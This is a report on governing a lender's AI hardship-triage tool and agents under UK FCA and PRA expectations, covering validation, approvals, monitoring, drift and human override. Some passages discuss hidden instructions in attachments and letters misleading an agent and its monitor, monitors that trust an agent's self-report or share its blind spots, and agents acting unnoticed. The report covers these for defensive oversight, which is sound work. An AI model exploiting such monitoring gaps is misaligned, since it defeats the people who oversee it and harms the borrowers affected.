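The lender should also measure how well its staff did the same job. If experienced employees used to miss 5% of seriously ill borrowers, a tool that misses 32% is much worse. If they missed 40% on busy days, the tool is still bad, but it is an improvement.

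Stress tests show how the tool behaves in conditions that ordinary messages do not create. For the hardship tool, the lender could:

- send three times the normal volume through it
- feed it messages that are garbled, very long or half finished
- hide instructions in attachments
- submit the same message 20 times to see whether the answer changes
- disconnect the vendor's service and see what happens to messages in the queue.

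The lender should run these tests on the complete tool as borrowers will use it. The FCA's September 2026 observations on advanced AI and cyber resilience discussed "harness engineering", which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes as the environment, controls and processes around a model that make its outputs useful, safe and reliable. A harness can also introduce faults. If the lender's web form cuts off messages after 200 characters, the model may never receive the sentence where a borrower says her husband has died. A test that pastes whole messages directly into the model would miss this.

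Even careful tests use old messages, and people write differently when they know a machine will process their request. According to Mondaq, the FCA suggests firms consider low-risk pilots before full deployment, so they find problems early. For the first month of the pilot, trained staff could read every message after the tool has sorted it, so that no borrower depends on the tool's decision.

According to the National Law Review, the FCA also found that some firms lacked formal processes to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. A manager who ordered good tests could struggle to prove it later if the results were kept only in someone's inbox.

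### Independent validation under SS1/23

The most developed UK standard for checking a model is in the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). Its definition of a model allows both the input and the output to be qualitative, so a tool that turns a borrower's message into a label can qualify. The PRA's web page introducing the statement, *SS1/23* (2023), states that the principles cover vendors' models and apply regardless of technology. A simple rule that sends any message containing "funeral" to staff is not a model, but the PRA expects sound, documented controls on such rules too.

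Validation under SS1/23 consists of an independent review of whether the model is suitable and conceptually sound, a check that the firm has implemented it correctly, and monitoring after launch to test whether it still performs as intended.

A suitability review of the hardship tool would examine the design's assumptions as well as the error rates. One is that borrowers in serious difficulty will mention it in writing. Many do not, because they are embarrassed or think it is none of the lender's business. A tool that classified every message perfectly would still miss them, so a validator might recommend that the form include a direct question. The implementation check should catch the web form that cuts messages short.

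The Prudential Regulation Authority expects validators to have taken no part in developing the model and have no stake in whether the firm approves it. Separate reporting lines and incentives can help keep validators independent, or an independent party can review the test results. If the lender's data team chose the vendor and promised the board a saving, neither the team nor the vendor should validate the tool.

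Firms sort their models into tiers by risk and check the riskier ones more rigorously and more often. The PRA associates higher risk with models that are hard to explain, outputs that are hard to anticipate or reproduce, and unstructured data. A language model that processes free text has all of these features. According to the Bank of England, members of the AI consortium observed in June 2026 that firms often classify generative AI as high risk under SS1/23, which may make it difficult to apply proportionate controls. One member questioned whether complexity alone should decide the rating. The objection is fair, but the hardship tool would deserve a high rating even if it were simple, because of the people it affects.

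Managers at firms outside the scope of SS1/23, such as consumer credit lenders, can still use the method. It is less clear whether the FCA would treat not using it as a failure to take reasonable steps. That probably depends on the size of the firm and on what the tool is used to decide.

A validator's findings can also count against a manager who ignores them. Under SS1/23, whoever approves a model should ensure that the firm acts on the validator's recommendations to fix or redevelop it. Suppose the validator writes that the lender should test the hardship tool on messages from seriously ill borrowers before launch, and the lender launches it without doing so. If the tool then misroutes 80 of these messages a week, the chief operations officer can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

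## The decision to deploy, and when it must be taken again

A validator can report how often the hardship tool makes mistakes, but a manager has to decide whether the lender should use it anyway. Firms can easily skip that decision. For example, procurement might sign the contract in January, the technology department might connect the tool in March "to see how it does", and by May it might be sorting every message. If the FCA later asked who had approved it, each department could say that another had.

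A decision to deploy is easier to defend if one named manager made it on a known date, for stated reasons and with conditions. The date matters because the regulators judge managers by what was reasonable at the time. Several senior managers may be responsible for the same tool, so the firm should record who decided and what the others agreed to. For the hardship tool, the chief operations officer would probably approve the launch, and the head of consumer lending would agree which borrowers must reach a trained person.

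### What the approver should have seen

The approver should first see why the firm needs the tool. Lewis Silkin report that the FCA is particularly critical of firms that deploy AI without first establishing the consumer need it is meant to address. The lender might find that borrowers in serious difficulty wait nine days for a call because staff answer messages in order of arrival. The tool may also save £400,000 a year, which is a legitimate reason too. The approver should see both figures, since a tool can save money without shortening the wait.

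The senior manager can then compare alternatives. The lender could hire more staff, or add a question about bereavement and illness to its web form. It could also use the same tool only to move urgent messages to the front of the queue, with staff still reading all of them. A bereaved borrower whom the tool missed would wait longer but would still reach a person. Using the tool this way would save much less money, so the vendor is unlikely to suggest it. The lender could also do nothing, although the nine-day wait is a reason not to.

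The approver should see the actual test results, broken down by type of borrower, and not just a statement that they were satisfactory. TSB's board had little more than such a statement about its main supplier.

The approver must then compare the remaining risks with the firm's risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk it will accept to achieve its aims. According to Mondaq, the FCA expects the board to set the risk appetite for AI. The National Law Review adds that this risk appetite should guide where and how the firm deploys AI, and that firms may need to adapt their risk frameworks.

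A statement such as "we have a low appetite for customer harm" gives the chief operations officer nothing to compare the results with. A usable limit would be that the tool may misroute no more than 2% of any group of borrowers who must reach a person. The board should also know that, with 300 messages a week from bereaved borrowers, this limit allows six mistakes a week, or about 310 a year.

Even when the limit is clear, a test may not show whether the tool meets it. Suppose the tool misroutes 3 of 300 test messages from bereaved borrowers, or 1%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.9%. The officer could order a larger test, or start using the tool in a way that does not leave borrowers dependent on it. If the tool clearly fails the limit, the officer cannot waive it, because the limit belongs to the board. The board may have good reasons to raise the limit,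 but raising it whenever a tool fails would leave it with little effect.

The papers should also include dissent. The leader of the hardship team, for example, may believe that people hide their distress when they write to a lender. The officer can overrule her, but should write down her objection and the answer to it. Some managers will worry that a recorded warning could later count against them. It could, but leaving it out may not protect them, because the team leader will probably remember giving it.

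Finally, the approver should decide what would make the lender stop using the tool. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that firms the FCA considers to be deploying AI safely commonly have clearly defined escalation triggers. These are best set before launch, when nobody yet has a successful project to defend.

### Governance added after launch

Some firms in the FCA's October 2026 examples deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, and others had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses. The National Law Review reports that adding governance later left gaps in accountability. In a speech on the day the examples came out, the FCA's Jessica Rusu said retrofitting governance was the wrong way round.

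Almost all the firms in the October 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies. The problem may therefore lie more in individual tools that never went through the process than in missing policies. Examples include a tool still in use after a trial that nobody ended, or a feature added by a software update.

Some steps that a firm skips before deployment are hard to take later. If the lender never measured how well its staff sorted messages, it cannot easily find out once they have left. After signing the contract, it also has less power to negotiate notice of model changes. A committee that reviews the tool in June, three months after launch, knows that refusing approval would mean finding two dozen people to sort messages by hand.

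A manager who discovers an unapproved tool can decide at that point whether the lender should keep using it, but should not backdate the approval. They can send more messages to staff until the tests are complete.

The Paypers reports that one firm in the FCA's examples had set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment. Such a panel can ask whether the firm should go ahead with a use at all, which validators usually do not ask. For example, if a validator confirms that the hardship tool can detect signs of gambling in a borrower's message, the panel might still ask whether borrowers would expect that, and whether the lender could later use the information to refuse them credit.

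A panel's value depends on whether it can refuse proposals or only comment on them, and on whether it sees them early enough to change them. A small lender might get much of the benefit by asking a debt adviser and a non-executive director to spend an afternoon reviewing a proposal. The National Law Review notes that smaller firms can govern AI effectively with targeted, scaled controls.

### Pilots and staged release

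Regulation Tomorrow reports that some firms adopting the most advanced models for cyber security use targeted deployments to test whether the organisation is ready before they scale up. These are similar to the low-risk pilots the FCA suggests. The FCA also supports some firms' trials through AI Live Testing, part of its AI Lab, but it planned only two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each (FCA, 2025), so most managers will have to design their own pilots.

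A pilot is only useful if the firm knows what it is supposed to find out. The lender could release the hardship tool in four stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it should establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow running, four weeks | The tool labels all 10,000 messages a week, but staff still read and route every one | Error rates for each group, on current messages |
| Small live trial, six weeks | The tool routes 200 messages a week, and staff check each one within a day | What borrowers do on the automated route, and whether staff can stop the tool |
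| Partial release, two months | The tool routes 2,000 messages a week, and staff check a sample | Whether sampling finds the errors that full checking found |
| Full release | The tool routes all messages except those reserved for staff | Whether the lender can still cope if the tool fails |

The small trial cannot replace shadow running, even though shadow running saves no money. Only about 3% of messages come from bereaved borrowers, so a trial of 200 messages a week would include about six of them each week. Shadow running would include about 1,200 in four weeks. If the tool misrouted 12 of those, its true error rate for these messages would probably be below 1.8%, within the board's limit. A second reader would have to settle the cases where the tool and the staff disagreed, and messages that both got wrong would go uncounted.

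Shadow running cannot show what happens to borrowers after the tool has sorted them, because no borrower has yet used the automated route. Some may give up halfway through the form, or accept the first option because they are too tired to read the others. To find this out, the lender has to let some borrowers use the route, and should choose them at random, because a trial limited to mobile app users could easily look better than the full release.

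A firm should set the pass mark for each stage before the stage begins, and the pilot must be able to fail. If the lender has already told 20 staff that their jobs will end in April, it has in effect decided on full release, whatever the pilot shows.

### The model that updates weekly

All of this assumes that the tool does not change after the lender approves it. The FCA raised this problem in *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a speech given on 28 January 2026 to firms testing AI with the regulator's support. Sheldon Mills, who was leading the review, asked what reasonable steps look like "when the model you rely on updates weekly". Mills also raised the cases of a model with components the firm does not directly control and one that behaves differently as soon as new data arrives.

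Mills argued that regulatory frameworks assumed that systems updated occasionally, models behaved predictably and firms clearly held the responsibility. Mills said that AI challenged all three assumptions and that harm could now spread in hours, but left the question open and said the FCA's approach was not changing. The review later concluded that the regulatory framework remained fit for purpose, according to Mondaq's *The Mills Review*. The October examples come closer to an answer by recommending that firms make arrangements to anticipate and plan for model changes, but the manager must still decide what to do when a model changes.

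Requiring the manager to approve each new version is unworkable. A firm with 40 tools that update weekly would need 2,080 approvals a year, or eight every working day. At half an hour each, these would take four hours a day, and the manager would soon be signing without reading. Delaying an update for approval can also do harm, for example if it fixes a security flaw.

It is better for the manager to approve a procedure for changes. The lender keeps a fixed set of messages that staff have already classified, and runs each new version on them before it goes live. If the version passes, the head of customer operations accepts it and logs the result. If it fails, the decision returns to the chief operations officer. Where possible, staff should also read the messages that the old and new versions route differently, because the fixed set only tests for failures that somebody has thought of. If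 the versions route 140 of a week's 10,000 messages differently, reading those messages takes about 12 hours.

The lender should compare each update with the version the officer approved, not with last week's. If it accepted any version whose error rate was no more than 0.2 percentage points above the previous week's, the rate could rise by more than ten points in a year without a failed test.

The PRA also seems to treat self-adjusting models as a matter of change control. In *PS6/23*, its policy statement on model risk principles for banks, it merged its expectation for models that recalibrate dynamically with its expectation on model changes.

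The procedure works less well if the vendor updates the model without notice, because the lender can then test only a version that is already live. If an update raised the error rate among bereaved borrowers from 1% to 10% just after a weekly test, the tool would misdirect about 30 of them before the next test. Daily tests would reduce that to four or five. If that is still too many, the lender should insist on a fixed version or keep the tool away from messages from bereaved borrowers.

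### When the manager should decide again

Some changes are too important for a standing procedure. For the hardship tool, a reasonable division would be:

| Change | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| New model version that passes the fixed tests | Head of customer operations |
| New instructions, thresholds or routing rules that pass the tests | Head of customer operations |
| Any change that fails a test | Chief operations officer |
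| A new use or a new group of customers | Chief operations officer, as for a new tool |
| More autonomy | Chief operations officer, as for a new tool |
| A stopping condition met in live use | Staff suspend the tool, and the chief operations officer decides whether to restart it |
| Twelve months without a fresh decision | Chief operations officer |

The second row covers the parts of the tool outside the model. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model risk framework to complex rules that materially affect business decisions.

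New uses can begin without anyone proposing them. The collections team might notice that the tool labels each message and start using the labels to decide whom to chase first. Nobody would have tested the labels for that purpose, and a borrower wrongly marked as routine would be harmed by the new use as well as the original one.

An increase in autonomy is also easy to miss, because the software may not change. The Mills Review describes five levels of autonomy, which Mondaq summarises. At the first, AI helps a person on demand. At the fourth, it acts while a person signs off key steps, and at the fifth a person only monitors what it does. Suppose the lender's agent prepares payment breaks for staff to approve. Staff accept 99% of them, so someone removes the approval step to save time. The agent has moved from the fourth level to the fifth with the same model and test scores, and the 1%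 of payment breaks that staff would have rejected now go through.

### A specimen approval record

The chief operations officer could record the whole decision on one page, with the test reports attached. In this example, the lender has finished shadow running and wants to begin the small live trial.

| Line | Entry | What it would help to prove later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Approved on 8 January 2027 for 200 randomly chosen messages a week, for six weeks from 11 January. Wider use needs a new decision. | When the manager decided, and how much they allowed |
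| Owner | Chief operations officer. The head of consumer lending has agreed the list of borrowers who must reach a person. | Who was responsible for what |
| Tool | Vendor's version 4.2, plus our rule on bereavement. It sorts messages and cannot write to borrowers or change accounts. | That the tests covered the version in use, and that any wider powers came later |
| Need | Borrowers in serious difficulty wait nine days for a call. Target: two days. Expected saving at full release: £400,000 a year. | That the tool had a purpose for customers, and that the manager knew about the financial incentive |
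| Alternatives | Eight more staff would cut the wait only to five days. Using the tool just to rank the queue is our fallback. Keeping the present system would leave the wait at nine days. | That the manager compared options before accepting the vendor's |
| Tests | Shadow running, 2 to 29 November 2026. Misrouted: 12 of 1,200 bereaved borrowers and 9 of 1,000 seriously ill borrowers. Staff misrouted 30 and 22. | What the manager knew about the people most at risk |
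| Remaining risk | About five such borrowers misrouted a week at full volume. Within the board's 2% limit. We had only 22 messages in Welsh, so those go to staff. | That the manager applied the risk appetite and limited the tool where evidence was thin |
| Dissent | The hardship team leader says borrowers hide distress in writing. The form now asks directly and offers a call. She remains doubtful. | That the manager heard the objection and acted on it |
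| Stop if | A borrower on the list waits more than one working day because of the tool, or the vendor changes the version without notice. Any duty manager may suspend it. | That staff had authority to act, and knew when to |
| Decide again | At the end of the trial, or earlier if the tool fails a test or anyone proposes a new use or more autonomy. | That the approval had limits |

The record would show what the officer considered, but it would not prove that the decision was right or that the test figures were accurate. The FCA could also use it to identify a step that nobody took, if the tool were still routing messages in May without a second decision, or if a duty manager had asked to suspend it and been refused.

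## What monitoring must tell the manager

The approval record allows any duty manager to suspend the hardship tool if it makes a bereaved borrower wait more than one working day. But the manager has to know about the delay, and at full release the borrower's message will be one of about 8,000 that go down the automated route each week. If nobody looks for such messages, the lender will never use this stopping condition.

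The chief operations officer therefore depends on management information, the regular figures and reports that show how an area is performing. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services FCA developments and emerging enforcement risks* (2025) gave failure to monitor AI outputs as an example of weak governance that could breach the FCA's Principles for Businesses, its most general rules for firms. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, firms that use AI safely in the FCA's October 2026 examples monitor live outcomes so they can deal with problems quickly.

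### The tool, the borrowers and the controls

The lender needs to monitor the tool, what happens to borrowers, and whether its own checks are taking place, because a problem in one may not show up in the others.

| What the lender monitors | Typical figures | What these figures can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool | Error rate by group, drift, hours out of service, version in use | Borrowers who take the right route and then give up |
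| Outcomes for borrowers | Complaints, refused payment breaks, abandoned forms and later missed payments, all by group | Recent faults, because some harm takes months to appear |
| The controls | Checks completed, alerts answered on time, results of practice suspensions | Errors that no check was designed to find |

Figures about the tool are the easiest to collect, and the vendor often supplies them. Uptime is the least informative of these for the manager, because it does not depend on where the messages go.

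Complaints are useful but incomplete, because a borrower whom the tool misdirected usually doesn't know there was another route, and may have more pressing things to do than complain. The lender could also telephone 50 borrowers a month who used the automated route and ask whether they got what they needed. It should record the answers separately for groups such as bereaved and seriously ill borrowers, and call extra people from the small groups.

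The controls are the easiest thing for firms to forget to monitor. Suppose staff are supposed to reread 200 messages a week, but in August half the team is on holiday and they manage only 60. The weekly report still reads "no serious errors found". The chief operations officer would interpret that differently if the report also gave the number of messages checked. Another figure to collect is how often staff reject the tool's decisions, although it is hard to interpret.

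### How many outputs to check

Suppose 0.2% of the tool's 10,000 weekly messages are seriously wrong. About 20 people a week then don't get a conversation they needed. Each week, staff reread a random sample of 100 messages.

Any one message has a 99.8% chance of being free of serious error. The chance that all 100 are free of serious error is 0.998 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 82%, so the check has only an 18% chance of finding even one of the mistakes. In general, if a proportion *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At five minutes a message, larger checks would cost the lender this much time:

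| Messages checked in a week | Chance of finding at least one serious error | Staff time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 18% | 8 hours |
| 500 | 63% | 42 hours |
| 1,000 | 86% | 83 hours |
| 1,500 | 95% | 125 hours |

A 95% chance would take three or four full-time employees, at a lender that bought the tool partly to save staff time.

With the small check, there is a 20% chance that the chief operations officer will receive eight reports in a row with no errors found. By then the tool will have misdirected about 160 people. The reports would all be accurate, but a reader could easily take them as proof that the tool was working. When the sample does contain an error, the reported error rate for that week will be at least 1%, which is five times the true rate. The officer should look at several months together before judging the error rate.

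A random check of 100 is still likely to find large faults. If an update raised the serious error rate to 3%, the check would have a 95% chance of finding an example in the first week.

### Looking where errors are likely

The lender can do much better by choosing its 100 messages differently. All 20 serious errors are on the automated route, so checking any of the 2,000 messages that went to staff won't find them. Some messages on the automated route are also more suspicious than others, such as those that mention a hospital or a solicitor, or those from people who wrote again within a week or abandoned the form halfway through.

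Suppose 500 of the 8,000 automated messages have at least one of these signs, and 15 of the 20 errors are among them. The error rate in this smaller pool is 3%, so a random 100 from it would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error, compared with 18% before. The review would still take eight hours.

Targeted sampling depends on someone having guessed what errors look like. The other five errors are among the 7,500 messages with no warning sign, where a new kind of failure would probably also start. The lender should therefore also check a smaller random sample, and use what staff find to update the list of warning signs.

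Monitoring must also report the two samples separately. A board that mistook the 3% for the tool's overall error rate would believe that the tool was letting down 300 people a week. A falling error rate in the targeted sample may mean that the tool has improved, or that borrowers have begun to describe their troubles in words that are not on the list.

### Measuring drift

Sampling finds individual errors. A drift measure compares the whole stream of messages with the ones the lender used for testing, and a difference can be a sign that the tests no longer apply. A common drift measure, borrowed from credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides its cases into bands and compares the share in each band at testing, *e*, with the share now, *a*. For each band it calculates (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*), where ln is the natural logarithm, and adds up the results. If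 the shares have not changed, the index is zero.

The lender could apply this to the length of borrowers' messages:

| Length | Share at testing | Share now | Contribution to the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 words | 60% | 45% | 0.043 |
| 50 to 150 words | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Over 150 words | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.120 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 deserves investigation, and anything higher indicates a serious shift. At 0.12, someone should read a batch of the long messages. They might find that borrowers' AI assistants wrote many of them. The index does not show whether the tool handles those messages badly, so the lender would need to test the tool on them.

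The conventional limits can be much too loose for a tool like this one. Suppose the share of messages going to trained staff falls from 20% to 16%. The index is (−0.04 × ln 0.8) + (0.04 × ln 1.05), or about 0.011, which is far below 0.1. Yet 400 fewer people a week are reaching trained staff. A manager who is told that drift is "within tolerance" should ask how many people a change of that size could affect.

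### Why a dashboard is not enough

Many firms would put all these figures on a dashboard, a screen of charts with green, amber and red lights. A dashboard alone is weak evidence of reasonable steps, because the duty concerns what the manager did to avoid the breach, and looking at a chart doesn't prevent one. It can even count against the manager. If the error rate for bereaved borrowers turned amber in March and the minutes read "noted" every month until August, the FCA would know when the chief operations officer could have acted.

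The evidence is much better if the firm can show which decision a figure led to. For example, its records might show that the rate went amber on 4 March, that the head of customer operations routed all messages mentioning a funeral to staff on 5 March, and that the rate was back to normal by 20 March. A decision to do nothing can also be reasonable if someone wrote down the reason.

To make this happen reliably, the lender needs to agree in advance which figures require a response, who must respond, and who hears about it if they don't. The National Law Review lists clear escalation routes and trained oversight functions among the FCA's examples of good practice. After full release, the lender's arrangements might look like this:

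| Trigger | Who acts | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff find a bereaved or seriously ill borrower on the automated route | Hardship team leader | Calls the borrower that day and logs the error |
| Staff find five or more such borrowers in a week | Head of customer operations | Sends similar messages to staff by the next working day and tells the chief operations officer |
| The tool identifies fewer than 250 bereavements in a week, against a usual 300 | Duty manager | Suspends the automated route and looks for a fault |
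| Staff miss the weekly check twice running | Chief operations officer | Finds more staff or reduces the tool's volume |
| Nobody answers an alert within a day | Chief operations officer | Takes over the alert |

In the trial, the first trigger could suspend the tool. It no longer does, because at full volume even a tool within the board's limit will misroute a few of these borrowers each week, and the old condition would keep it switched off permanently. This change relaxes the control, and the chief operations officer should approve it openly.

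The trigger of 250 in the third row allows for chance variation. If about 300 bereaved borrowers write in during a normal week, the number will vary by about 17 either way (roughly the square root of 300) and will hardly ever fall below 250 by chance. But if the tool missed 20 of these borrowers, the count would fall only to 280, which would look like an ordinary quiet week. The trigger can therefore detect a large drop in performance, but the lender still needs sampling to find smaller failures.

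Stricter thresholds are not always safer. If the lender tracked 30 figures and set each threshold so strictly that it was crossed by chance one week in 20, staff would investigate one or two false alarms a week and would probably stop taking them seriously.

The chief operations officer does not need to see all 30. A weekly page might list the serious errors by group, the alerts still open, the checks that staff missed and any changes in the tool. The board needs even less detail, but Mondaq reports that the FCA expects the board to receive regular management information to monitor outcomes.

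### When the tool changes and the monitoring does not

The Paypers reports that some firms in the FCA's examples changed a system without updating its monitoring. This is easy to do because the old reports keep arriving and still look normal.

Suppose the lender designs its weekly check when the hardship tool only chooses a route. In June it lets the tool write replies as well, and some of them promise payment breaks that the lender doesn't offer. Staff carry out the check as designed and report 99.8% accuracy, but the check covers only the routes, and the replies are now the part of the tool most likely to cause trouble.

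The lender could prevent this by asking, before it approves any change, what could go wrong as a result that its current reports would miss. For the replies, this might be false promises, so staff would compare a sample of replies with the options the lender offers. The tool should not start writing replies until that check exists.

The same problem arises when the borrowers change. A lender that buys another company's loans may acquire thousands of customers who write in Polish, and an error rate for all borrowers would not show how often the tool makes mistakes with these customers.

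### How long harm continues

The number of people a fault harms is roughly the number it harms each day multiplied by the days it takes to notice the fault, decide what to do and do it. Suppose a change by the vendor causes the hardship tool to misdirect 100 bereaved borrowers a week, or about 14 a day. The lender might respond in either of these ways:

| | Weekly sample, monthly committee | Daily targeted sample, duty manager with authority to suspend |
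| --- | --- | --- |
| From fault to detection | 9 days | 1 day |
| From detection to decision | 24 days | Half a day |
| From decision to stopping the harm | 2 days | Half a day |
| Borrowers misdirected | 500 | About 30 |

Most of the delay in the slower case comes after someone has found the fault. Buying better monitoring software that detected the fault in one day would spare about 115 people if the lender still waited 24 days for the committee. If the lender instead kept the weekly sample and let a duty manager decide within half a day, it would spare about 335, probably at less cost.

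After stopping the tool, the lender still has to find and help the people it misdirected. It can find them only if it has kept each message, the tool's decision and the version of the tool that made it. According to Legal 500, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, also expects businesses to deal promptly with problems caused by customer-facing agents, particularly problems that may affect vulnerable customers or large numbers of people.

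Managers may have almost no time to respond to a problem with an agent. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in June 2026 that risks from agents could "materialise at great speed". The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports the FSB's concern that agents might depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly. The FSB's proposed non-binding practices include limits on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size.

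Suppose the lender's agent can grant one payment break a second. It could work through a backlog of 3,000 requests in 50 minutes, and a daily check would reveal any fault only after it had finished. The simplest remedy is to limit the agent's speed. A cap of 60 breaks an hour, day and night, would still cover 10,000 requests a week. If an hourly check reliably caught the fault and someone was always on duty to stop the agent, it could grant only about 60 unsuitable breaks.

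### Automated monitors

No team can read every output of a busy tool, so firms also use software to check them. Some monitors are simple rules, such as an alert when a message on the automated route contains the word "funeral". Others are language models that check the first model's work. Regulators are also experimenting with "monitoring agents" to verify compliance, according to *The future of agentic AI* by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators that includes the FCA.

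Suppose the lender has a second model read all 8,000 messages on the automated route. It catches 18 of the 20 serious errors but also flags 2% of the other messages, or about 160. Staff then have 178 messages to read, only one in ten of which contains a serious error. Reading them takes 15 hours and finds 18 people who need help. A random check of 1,500 messages would take 125 hours and find about three.

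The assumption that the monitor catches 18 out of 20 errors may be wrong. A monitor built on the same model as the tool, or a similar one, may misread the same sentences. It might then catch only five of the 20, and the monthly report would show fewer errors than before. The lender can test for this by planting messages that it knows should go to trained staff and counting how many the monitor flags. It should also have staff read some of the messages that the monitor passed.

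Monitors of AI agents can also fail in other ways. A hidden instruction in a letter can mislead the monitor as well as the agent. A monitor that reads only the agent's own account of its work will accept that a borrower's proof of income has arrived because the agent has ticked the box, so it needs to check the document store. The DRCF paper also says that users may struggle to follow an agent that compares, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously, and that an alert raised after the payment may come too late to prevent the harm. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

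An automated monitor therefore needs its own owner, tests and a plan for when its supplier changes it. A chief operations officer who is told that a second AI monitors the first should ask how many known errors the monitor missed last month.

### Continuous assurance of agents

The FCA has said that agentic systems require what The Paypers calls "continuous, conditional assurance". "Continuous" presumably means that a firm keeps gathering evidence that the agent is safe while it works, rather than relying on launch tests and an annual review. "Conditional" probably means that the agent keeps its powers only while that evidence holds up.

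For example, the lender could let the agent grant payment breaks of up to three months as long as it passes an hourly check. The check would compare each break with the documents on file and look for attempts to open unrelated accounts. If the agent failed the check, it would automatically lose the power to grant breaks and could only prepare them for staff to approve. A manager would decide whether to restore the power.

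The fallback has to be realistic. If the agent normally grants 1,000 breaks a day and staff can approve 150, a failed check on Monday will leave a queue of 850 people by evening. Managers who know this will be tempted to restore the agent's powers too soon. The lender would do better to decide beforehand which requests are most urgent and keep enough trained staff to handle them.

### Reporting failures and near-misses

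Firms will have to report some of what monitoring finds to the FCA, which will extend its major-incident rules to cover significant failures and near-misses involving AI tools. Rusu (2026), in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, said that "near-miss reporting for agentic AI is becoming a national security priority" and is also a regulatory one.

Neither Legal 500 nor The Paypers identifies the rules that will change or gives a start date for the extension. The change may be the FCA's new regime for reporting operational incidents, which is due to take effect in March 2027, but firms should confirm the scope and date with the FCA. Firms must already report serious failures, because Principle 11 of the Principles for Businesses requires them to disclose anything the FCA would reasonably expect to be told about. SC4 puts a similar obligation on senior managers.

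Firms' reporting processes may not be ready for AI failures. According to the FCA's 2026 speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, technology and cyber issues accounted for 98% of the operational incidents that firms reported in the previous year. Staff recognise an outage or a hacked account as an incident, but they may not see one in a tool that runs normally while misdirecting 20 borrowers a week. The hardship team will probably discover that problem, but the technology department usually files the reports. The lender should tell both teams what to look for and give them the same place to report it.

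It is also unclear which near-misses will count as "significant". A test that rejects a faulty version before launch is probably just a control working as intended. It is different if the agent grants 400 unsuitable payment breaks overnight and an employee cancels them before any borrower hears about it. Nobody was harmed, but only because the employee happened to start early. Until the FCA clarifies this, the lender should log such events according to the harm they could have caused, and the chief operations officer should decide promptly whether to report them.

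## Whether people can really override the tool

A person overrides an AI tool by rejecting, correcting or stopping what it has decided or is doing. For example, an employee overrides a lender's AI agent by cancelling 400 unsuitable payment breaks before any borrower hears about them. Most firms that use AI would say their staff can do this, but whether they can in practice depends on details that a policy seldom covers, such as how many cases each reviewer handles in an hour and whether the duty manager's login still works.

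### Kinds of override

With approval before each action, the lender's agent prepares a payment break, but a member of staff must agree before it takes effect. With supervision, the agent grants breaks by itself while someone watches and can step in on a particular case. A stop control halts the agent's work on all cases. A fallback is how the lender deals with borrowers once the agent has stopped, for example by having trained staff read the messages.

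Firms may call all of these "human oversight", but a firm can have one without the others. A lender whose staff approve every break may be unable to switch the agent off if it starts opening the wrong accounts while preparing those breaks. A stop control is also of little use without a fallback, because nobody will want to stop the agent if that leaves 2,000 borrowers a day without an answer.

Approval and supervision differ most when nobody responds. If the whole team is off sick, an agent that needs approval does nothing and borrowers wait, while a supervised agent carries on.

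### The Mills Review's five levels

The Mills Review names its five levels of autonomy after the role that is left for the person. It does not match them to kinds of override, but for the lender's hardship work the match would be roughly this:

| Level and role | Example at the lender | Override that matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | An adviser asks the tool to summarise a long letter | The adviser ignores or corrects the summary |
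| 2. Collaborator | The adviser and the tool draft a repayment plan together | The adviser rewrites the plan |
| 3. Consultant | The tool compares the options and recommends one | The adviser chooses another |
| 4. Approver | The agent prepares a payment break for an adviser to authorise | Approval before each action |
| 5. Observer | The agent grants breaks within set limits and staff monitor the results | Supervision, a stop control and a fallback |

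The third level is the least clear. In one passage of the review, the AI recommends and the person decides, while in another the AI leads and the person gives guidance. A manager can find out which description fits a particular tool by checking what happens to a recommendation if the person does nothing.

The levels describe what people do, not how sophisticated the software is. The hardship tool only sorts messages, but at full release it is at level five for the 8,000 messages a week that take the automated route, because nobody approves those decisions. Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. If a lender replaces an automatic credit score with an AI model, people's role hardly changes, because nobody reviewed each score before. The hardship tool replaced staff who read every message, so the lender removed a check, though it may never have thought of their reading as one.

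Mills expects firms to automate more routine, easily reversed work and to keep stronger controls over actions that are high in value or matter a great deal to a customer. It is seldom practical for staff to approve every decision. At two minutes each, approving 10,000 decisions a week would take 333 hours, the work of nine or ten full-time staff. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables thought that AI agents challenged the idea of a "human in the loop". Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said in June 2026 that relying on one for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (quoted by rationals in *Agents of Change, Indeed*). The lender could have staff approve any break longer than three months and any break for a bereaved or seriously ill borrower, and let the agent grant the rest under supervision.

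### What a working override needs

Mills warns that it will not be enough to say that a person remains in the loop. Firms need to be clear about what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, and how they record a challenge or escalate it. To override the tool in practice, the person also needs authority, time, skill and some assurance that doing so will not count against them.

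Authority to override the tool has to include the technical means to do so. The lender's policy may let any duty manager suspend the tool, but if only the vendor can switch it off, the duty manager has to call the vendor and ask.

A reviewer's time to override the tool is the number of minutes available per case. For someone with a stop control, it depends on how fast the agent works and how soon an alert arrives. Mills notes that oversight can weaken when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. These problems make each other worse, because a reviewer with 20 seconds per case has little choice but to trust the model's label.

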